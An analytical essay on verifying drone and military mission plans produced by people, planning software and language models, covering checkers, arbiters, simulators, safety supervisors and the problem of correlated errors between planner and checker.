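The 97% figure covers only the production of these outline plans, which is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how to reach an executable plan. It is not the chance that a finished operation would succeed. If each step were right 97% of the time and errors were independent, all 13 would be right only about 67% of the time. This illustrates how errors can accumulate, but it isn't a forecast, because real errors are unlikely to be independent and later steps may correct earlier ones.

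When the Air Force published the results in January 2026, Ohlund said that none of the six tools was ready for operational use. He also said that his team had not observed any hallucinations, meaning invented facts. A plan can still include the wrong sensor even if all its facts are true. The DASH-3 results don't establish that the problems in DASH-2 had gone away, because the two used different tasks and possibly different tools.

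One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, said she had been sceptical but found the tools easy to use, and that they provided "a solid starting point to build from". Her reaction suggests that direct experience can make people more willing to use machine plans. But the computer in the Texas case also gave the airline pilots a starting point, and the comparison of 97% and 48% does not show whether Nguyen's group could recognize a bad one.

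### Six thousand plans and one reviewer

A person who spent one minute on each plan would need 100 hours to review the 6,000 that one vendor produced in an hour. Even at the best tool's error rate in DASH-3, about 180 of them would be unsound. The plans cover 20 problems, about 300 for each, and the reviewer needs only one good plan per problem. If software narrowed them down to three per problem, the reviewer could check the remaining 60 in an hour at the same pace.

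The reviewer then depends on how the software chooses the three plans to show. Choosing those with the highest scores can favour the planner's mistakes. Suppose a commander wants images of a port under thick cloud. Of 300 plans, 290 send a distant aircraft with radar, which works through cloud, and score up to 80 points. The other ten send a nearby aircraft with an ordinary camera, and score 90 because the aircraft arrives sooner and the planner does not account for the cloud. The reviewer would see three bad plans, even though only about 3% of the 300 are bad.

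An officer comparing those three might spend the available time deciding which camera aircraft has the best route. The work would look careful, but any of the three plans would fail. Producing more plans makes this worse because rare errors are more likely to appear at the top of a larger set.

A better filter would check plans against written requirements before ranking them, as the Air Force Research Laboratory's tools do for drone routes. A rule that cameras need a clear view would remove all ten bad plans, provided the filter gets its weather report from a source other than the planner's faulty data. The software could then apply Layton and colleagues' idea and show the best plan of each distinct type. Even if nobody had written the camera rule, the officer would see a radar plan beside a camera plan and have a reason to ask about the weather.

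The filter needs checking too, because nobody sees the plans it rejects. If it wrongly requires a clear view for radar as well, it will discard the 290 good plans. Reviewers could examine a small random sample of the rejects. A reviewer who looked at 20 of 300 rejects would almost certainly notice that most were good, but would be much less likely to find a single excellent plan discarded by mistake.

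### Checking the plans people make

If the share of manual plans that are good in unfamiliar situations is anywhere near 48%, those plans need the same checks as automated ones. Otherwise, people would reject automated plans for faults that nobody looks for in the manual replacements. The approval calculation for the river mission valued a manual plan at 6 points. If only 48% of manual plans were good and the rest did as much harm as a bad automated plan, the average would be −16 points. Rejecting the automated plan would then be a serious mistake unless someone checked its replacement.

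A later Global Hawk accident shows how an unchecked omission by people can contribute to a crash. Everstine (2020), in *Oil Leak, Improper Mission Planning Caused 2018 RQ-4 Crash*, reports that a cracked oil line caused the drone's engine to fail on the way to the Middle East. The crews had not properly planned airfields to which it could divert, so they had fewer options when the engine failed, and the drone crashed into the sea.

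The aircraft's design makes such an omission hard to correct in flight. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, planners code a Global Hawk's waypoints weeks before the mission, including diversion sites the pilot can select. To use an airfield that is missing from the plan, the pilot would have to land manually, which Global Hawk pilots do not learn to do.

Although one came from software and the other from people, this fault and the 1999 taxi speed error were both in parts of the plan that mattered only if the flight went wrong. A reviewer following the intended route would see neither. A checker could assume an engine failure at each point along the route and report any stretch from which the aircraft could not glide to an airfield in the plan. It would need wind forecasts and a realistic glide range. On some ocean crossings, no suitable airfield may be within reach, and the commander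 would then have to decide whether to accept the risk or change the route.

Applying such checks to both human and machine plans would also allow a fairer comparison than the one in DASH-3, because a program that measures the distance to the nearest usable airfield applies the same test whoever wrote the plan. Experts would still have to judge tactics and the commander's intentions, but they would no longer have to look for missing airfields and impossible speeds.

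## Drone missions written by language models and checked by separate software

A language model is software that has learned patterns from large amounts of text and can turn ordinary speech or writing into instructions for a machine. In OPS-USERS, operators set each task's priority and time window on a map, whereas with a language model they can describe what they want in words. That might have helped the Navy's experts, who had trouble stating a mission in the form their software required.

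In January 2026, the Pentagon launched a $100 million contest for software that lets commanders direct swarms of drones by voice. At least two of the selected entries included an OpenAI model. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026) reports that the model would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions and would not control the swarm or choose targets. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that defence officials stressed the importance of limiting generative AI to translation. Even with that limit, a mistranslated order can send drones to the wrong place.

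### From a request to a mission

*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system. One program transcribes the operator's speech, and another identifies objects in the drones' video. A language model then fills in a form with the task's type, target, priority, area and any constraints. It then consults notes on search tactics and the drones' abilities, divides the task among the drones, puts the parts in order and writes the code that flies the drones.

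The operator now has to check both how the software interpreted the request and how it plans to carry out that interpretation. On the river mission, "check the bridges every 20 minutes" could mean visiting each bridge every 20 minutes, or visiting one bridge every 20 minutes and alternating between the two, which leaves each bridge unwatched for 40 minutes. If the commander meant the first but the software produced a faultless timetable for the second, an operator who looked only for late arrivals and low fuel would approve it.

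### Two models and an arbiter

*As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2026) describes a system that checks both the interpretation and the plan. The system writes missions for farm robots, not drones, but like drone missions, these are lists of places to visit and measurements to take.

In their example, the user asks the robot to go to the northernmost tree and take a temperature reading. If the reading is below 30 °C, the robot should measure carbon dioxide. Otherwise it should take a thermal picture. The system works as follows:

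1. Two separate copies of a language model receive the request, a list of the robot's possible actions and a map of the farm. One copy writes the mission. The other writes a specification in LTL, the logic that the Air Force Research Laboratory used for drone routes.
2. Software checks the format of each text and compares the number of tasks in the two. At this stage, the copies share nothing else.
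3. A program called Spot generates example sequences of events that the specification allows. An arbiter, either a person or a language model from another company, compares them with the request. If the arbiter rejects them, the second copy rewrites the specification.
4. Once the arbiter approves, a model checker called SPIN searches for any course of the mission that breaks the specification. If it finds one, the first copy rewrites the mission.

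With shortened names, the specification for the example is

go to tree ∧ ○(read temperature ∧ ○((below 30 ∧ ○measure CO₂) ∨ (30 or above ∧ ○take picture)))

The symbol ○ means "at the next step". One sequence Spot might show the arbiter is to go to the tree, read the temperature, find that it is low, and then measure carbon dioxide. The table shows what should happen if something goes wrong.

| Fault | Result |
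|---|---|
| The mission takes a picture when the temperature is low | SPIN finds the violation, and the first copy rewrites the mission |
| The specification calls for a picture when the temperature is low | The arbiter sees this in an example and rejects the specification |
| Both contain the same mistake | The arbiter rejects the specification. SPIN then finds the mistake in the mission. |
| The mission goes to the wrong tree but labels the action "go to tree" | The check passes, because the formula contains no coordinates |
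| The specification is wrong and the arbiter approves it | SPIN rejects a correct mission, and the first copy rewrites it to match the wrong specification |

The last fault follows from the system's rule that, once the arbiter has approved the examples, any disagreement is treated as a fault in the mission. Zuzuárregui and Carpin needed a rule like this because copies that cannot communicate may otherwise keep changing their answers without agreeing. The rule makes the arbiter's approval the most important step, although the arbiter sees only a sample of what the specification allows.

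The system also uses a restricted form of LTL that leaves out "always". This suits missions that end, but it makes permanent bans awkward to write. "Never enter the airfield's exclusion circle" would have to be written as "stay outside the circle until the mission is over".

### What the farm experiments found

Zuzuárregui and Carpin ran 14 missions five times each in simulation, with a language model as the arbiter. Some requests had exact wording, such as "less than 30 °C", and others used vaguer terms, such as "low". A third group came from farmers. An attempt counted as a success if the three language models agreed, SPIN found no violation and the mission did what the user wanted. Adding up their results gives these totals:

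| Requests | Successes | Conflicts detected | Conflicts resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 24 of 25 | 6 | 5 |
| Vague wording | 19 of 25 | 10 | 5 |
| From farmers | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 |

In one of the conflicts, a request for two carbon dioxide readings "of two trees next to each other" had at least three meanings: two readings between the trees, two at each tree, or one at each tree. After the arbiter rejected the first specification, the copy that had written it chose another meaning.

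Overall, 63 of the 70 attempts succeeded. The unresolved conflicts account for six of the seven failures. The seventh might have stopped before the arbiter saw it, or it might have been a wrong mission that passed every check. An operator would want to know which, because stopping early only wastes time, while the robot would carry out a wrong mission that had been approved. Zuzuárregui and Carpin do not report how many wrong missions passed.

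The perfect score on the farmers' requests is weak evidence for the check. The researchers collected about 50 requests from two farms and kept only those that suited the robot. None of the farmers asked for a conditional action, and the checks after the first comparison of task numbers found nothing to correct. The farmers did not act as arbiters, so the experiment does not show whether users can spot a misinterpretation in the examples.

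One of these successes also seems to have been dangerous. The results list five successes in five attempts for a mission to plant 300 feet of long beans, skip a row and plant bitter melon. Zuzuárregui and Carpin explain that a farmer who asked for a 300-foot row had overestimated the size of his field, which measured about 285 by 275 feet. This appears to be the same mission. The robot would have driven out of the field, even though the language models had the field's dimensions.

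The mistake was in the request, so comparing the mission with the request could not reveal it. Checking the mission against a fixed rule that the robot must stay inside the boundary would have revealed it. Zuzuárregui and Carpin recommend checking rules of this kind, which could apply to every mission regardless of the request.

### AeroEval's four checks

*AeroEval* (Astu, Rabha and Simmhan, 2026) checks drone missions partly by flying them in a simulator. A language model turns the user's request into a program, which then goes through four checks. If the program fails one, the language model receives a description of the fault and tries again.

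| Check | Method | A fault it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | A standard tool parses the program | Code that cannot run |
| Commands | Software looks up each command, and a language model checks their order | A command the drone does not have |
| Intent | A language model compares the program with the request | A delivery with no return flight |
| Flight path | A simulator flies the mission, and a language model compares the path with the request and the surroundings | A route through a building |

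Astu and colleagues tried five kinds of mission ten times each. Without the flight-path check, programs that had passed the first three checks flew delivery drones into a building in eight of ten runs. These programs also started farm surveys from the wrong edge in all ten runs, and drones inspecting radio towers flew at the wrong height or left gaps in their coverage in all ten. Without the first three checks, programs for finding and following a target used invalid commands in four of ten runs.

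With up to three rewrites, 44% of runs succeeded when the system used only the first three checks, 56% with only the flight-path check, and 88% with all four. In the main experiment, which allowed up to 15 attempts per run, the checks raised the success rate from 34% to 88%. The matching 88% is puzzling because tower inspections averaged 12.8 attempts in the main experiment.

The 88% success rate is the share of runs in which AeroEval's own checks accepted a program, not the share of missions that were right. Experts judged 15 simulated flights and found 12 faulty. The flight-path check accepted three of those 12, or 25%. With so few flights, the true rate of accepting faulty flights could plausibly be between about 9% and 53%. A language model currently works out the distance to each building from a list of coordinates and a written description. The check might improve if software measured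 the distance instead.

Repeated attempts increase the risk. Suppose a language model never writes a correct program for a mission, and the checks wrongly accept one bad program in ten. If the errors are independent, the chance that a bad program passes within 15 attempts is

1 − 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 79%.

Six of the ten tower inspections ended with an accepted program, but Astu and colleagues do not say how many of the six an expert would have accepted. They could find out by having experts review the final programs, or by running a separate check on them whose results never go back to the language model.

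The results for 20 simpler tasks are more reliable because each had a known correct path, and software measured whether the drone followed it to within two metres. AeroEval increased the number of successes from 11 to 19. Most real missions, however, have no known correct path to compare with the plan.

The process is also too slow for most decisions in flight. A successful run took about two minutes when the task was to find and follow a target, but up to 2.4 hours for a tower inspection. For the river mission, AeroEval might help before take-off, but probably not after a truck appears in the wood.

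### Rehearsing what the operator did not mention

A simulated flight tests a mission only under the conditions set in the simulator. *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (Duvvuru, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoSimTest, a tool for drone software developers that uses language models to write those conditions too. The tool draws on 205 records of past incidents to propose a mission along with its surroundings and weather. A person reviews the proposal before the simulation, and fixed rules reject missions that would fly above 400 feet or faster than 30 miles per hour.

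Incident records are useful because they come from neither the request nor the planner. Duvvuru and colleagues describe a drone that hit a tree after it switched from following a person on a scooter to following a dog that crossed its path. A developer is unlikely to think of that situation. On the river mission, a similar tool might test the plan in a headwind that nobody had mentioned.

Two of the researchers rated all 25 scenarios they generated as relevant and useful, but noticed that many were similar. They did not measure whether rehearsing a mission this way helps an operator decide whether to approve it.

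### Explaining a mission or limiting it

Ji and colleagues designed a search-and-rescue interface that lets an operator review a mission before the drones fly. It shows a plain-language summary of the mission and the code that will carry it out, and the operator can also read the language model's rationale. If the operator rejects the mission, they can explain why, and the model writes another.

Ten operators tested the interface with three simulated drones. Each used four methods in ten disaster scenes, for 400 trials in all. The table leaves out the fourth method, an unaided language model from 2023, which succeeded in 11% of its trials.

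| | Operator writes the code | Model's mission flies without confirmation | Operator confirms the model's mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that succeeded | 87% | 62% | 94% |
| Average mission time | 1,295 seconds | 387 seconds | 463 seconds |

The operators made a large difference, but not necessarily because they understood the model's reasoning. Without operator confirmation, half of the failures happened when drones entered zones of strong wind, which appeared at random after the first minute, so the original plan could not have allowed for them. An operator who received a weather alert could tell the software to avoid part of the map. The planner lacked this information, which was valuable regardless of how much the summary, rationale and code helped.

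Ji and colleagues did not report how often operators rejected good missions or approved bad ones, or test the interface without the rationale or the code. Their workload results are unclear because the score in their table is lower with confirmation than without it, but they describe an increase in the text. The time saving they measured over manual planning is probably larger than it would be in practice, since the manual group had to write and debug Python code instead of using an ordinary control station.

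The same language model also writes both the summary and the code, and the two may not match. Suppose that, according to the summary, the drones will stay two kilometres from the river's airfield, but the code sets the distance to 200 metres instead of 2,000. Only someone who reads the code would notice the error, and few operators could do that in the minute before a decision.

*A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2026) describes software, called a safety supervisor, that checks the operator's own commands rather than an automated plan. The commands may come by voice, gesture or button. If an operator tells a drone to go right, the supervisor predicts the path of the move, which can be up to one metre long. It checks the distance to the ground, obstacles and other drones, as well as the software's confidence in its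 interpretation of the command. If the path is too close to something, the supervisor shortens the move until it is safe or rejects it. It keeps checking during the move and can make the drone stop and hover.

The supervisor's limits protect the drone even if nobody reads an explanation, because they do not depend on the operator's judgement or on the program that interpreted the command. But the supervisor would not detect a misunderstanding that happens to be safe. If the interpreting program mistakes "go right" for "go left" and the air to the left is clear, the drone goes left. The supervisor could also reject a sensible command because of an error in its terrain map.

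The two designs would work well together, because an operator could use the summary to check how the software has interpreted the mission, and the supervisor could enforce clearances and speeds that operators have no time to check. However, the supervisor has been tested only in preliminary laboratory work with a simple simulated drone, and Nelson and colleagues report no study of operators using it. Astu and colleagues did not test AeroEval with operators either, although an expert reviewed three of its programs before they were flown on a small real drone. Of these systems, only the search-and-rescue interface has been studied with operators deciding whether to approve a mission.

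### Programs that failed on the same inputs

Using a second language model to check the first resembles N-version programming, an idea from the 1970s. Several people write the same program separately, and the computer uses the answer that most programs give. This works best if the programs fail independently. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are unrelated, both should fail on one input in a million.

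Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1984 and described the experiment in a 1986 journal paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of another, extensively tested program.

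Six of the programs never failed, and all of them were right on more than 99% of inputs. Yet as many as eight failed on the same input. If failures were independent, the chance of seeing such a case in a million tests would be only about 1 in 5,000, even if every program failed on 1% of inputs, which is worse than any of them did. Ganssle quotes the researchers' conclusion that their results reject the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

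Knight and Leveson had suspected that people make similar mistakes because some parts of a problem are harder than others. When they asked the students which parts had caused the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar.

Supporters of N-version programming objected to Knight and Leveson's experiment, and the two researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argued that experiments could not justify assuming that versions fail independently when the software must almost never fail. N-version programming has since become easy to try, and according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people are again writing many versions of a program, now with language models.

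The comparison with mission planning is imperfect. The students all wrote the same kind of program, whereas one of Zuzuárregui and Carpin's copies of the language model writes a mission and the other writes a specification, so the same programming mistake is less likely to appear in both. But misinterpretation may be a bigger problem than it was in the 1984 tests. Other programmers had already used the students' specification and the researchers had corrected it, while nobody has tested or corrected a farmer's or commander's request in this way.

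Suppose the planner misinterprets 10 requests in 100, and so does the checker. If their mistakes are independent, they will both be wrong on about one request in 100. But if the checker makes the same mistake on half of the requests that the planner misinterprets, it will pass a wrong mission for five requests in 100.

### What the planner and checker share

Zuzuárregui and Carpin tried to keep the planner and checker independent by limiting what the two shared. They found that exchanging even trivial information biased the language models, so they allowed only a comparison of the number of tasks. This restriction made the system less successful but gave the researchers more confidence in its results. They do not quantify the bias.

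Both copies still received the same request and farm description, and both were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Separate conversations prevent one copy from repeating the other's answer, but they do not remove habits that both learned in training. The researchers therefore used OpenAI's GPT-5 as the arbiter.

Checking programs with a model from another company may help, but that model can make the same mistakes. By default, AeroEval used OpenAI's o3-mini both to write programs and to check them, and Astu and colleagues acknowledge that this may produce correlated errors. They also had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judge the 15 flights that the experts had assessed. The two models agreed on 13 of the 15 (87%). o3-mini had wrongly accepted three flights and the models disagreed on only two, so Gemini must have wrongly accepted at least one of the same flights, assuming that both comparisons used the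 same o3-mini verdicts.

The table lists what a planner and checker may share, which errors they would then both miss, and what might reveal those errors.

| Shared | Error that both miss | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | An ambiguous phrase that both interpret the same way, or a mistake by the person who made the request | The commander, or fixed rules that apply to every mission |
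| Map | A new radio mast, or a field boundary in the wrong place | Recent images, or the drone's own sensors |
| Training data | The same wrong assumption about what people usually mean | A person who knows the mission, or simple software that measures distances and times |
| Simulator | Wind, a worn battery or an error in satellite navigation that the simulation leaves out | Test flights, or records of past flights |

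Replacing one item that the planning and checking programs share may leave the others in place. For example, a second simulator that uses the same map will still lack a radio mast that the map omits, and a second map will not help if both programs misunderstand which bridge the commander meant. A designer therefore has to decide which errors would do the most harm and choose a source of information that does not contain them.

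Software cannot settle an ambiguous request when the answer depends on something only the requester knows. A person can serve as the arbiter in Zuzuárregui and Carpin's system, but their approval is only useful if the examples reveal the ambiguity. For "check the bridges every 20 minutes", a single timetable with a visit every 20 minutes might look right at a glance. Two timetables side by side, one with a visit to each bridge every 20 minutes and one that alternates between them, would show the commander that the request has more than one meaning.
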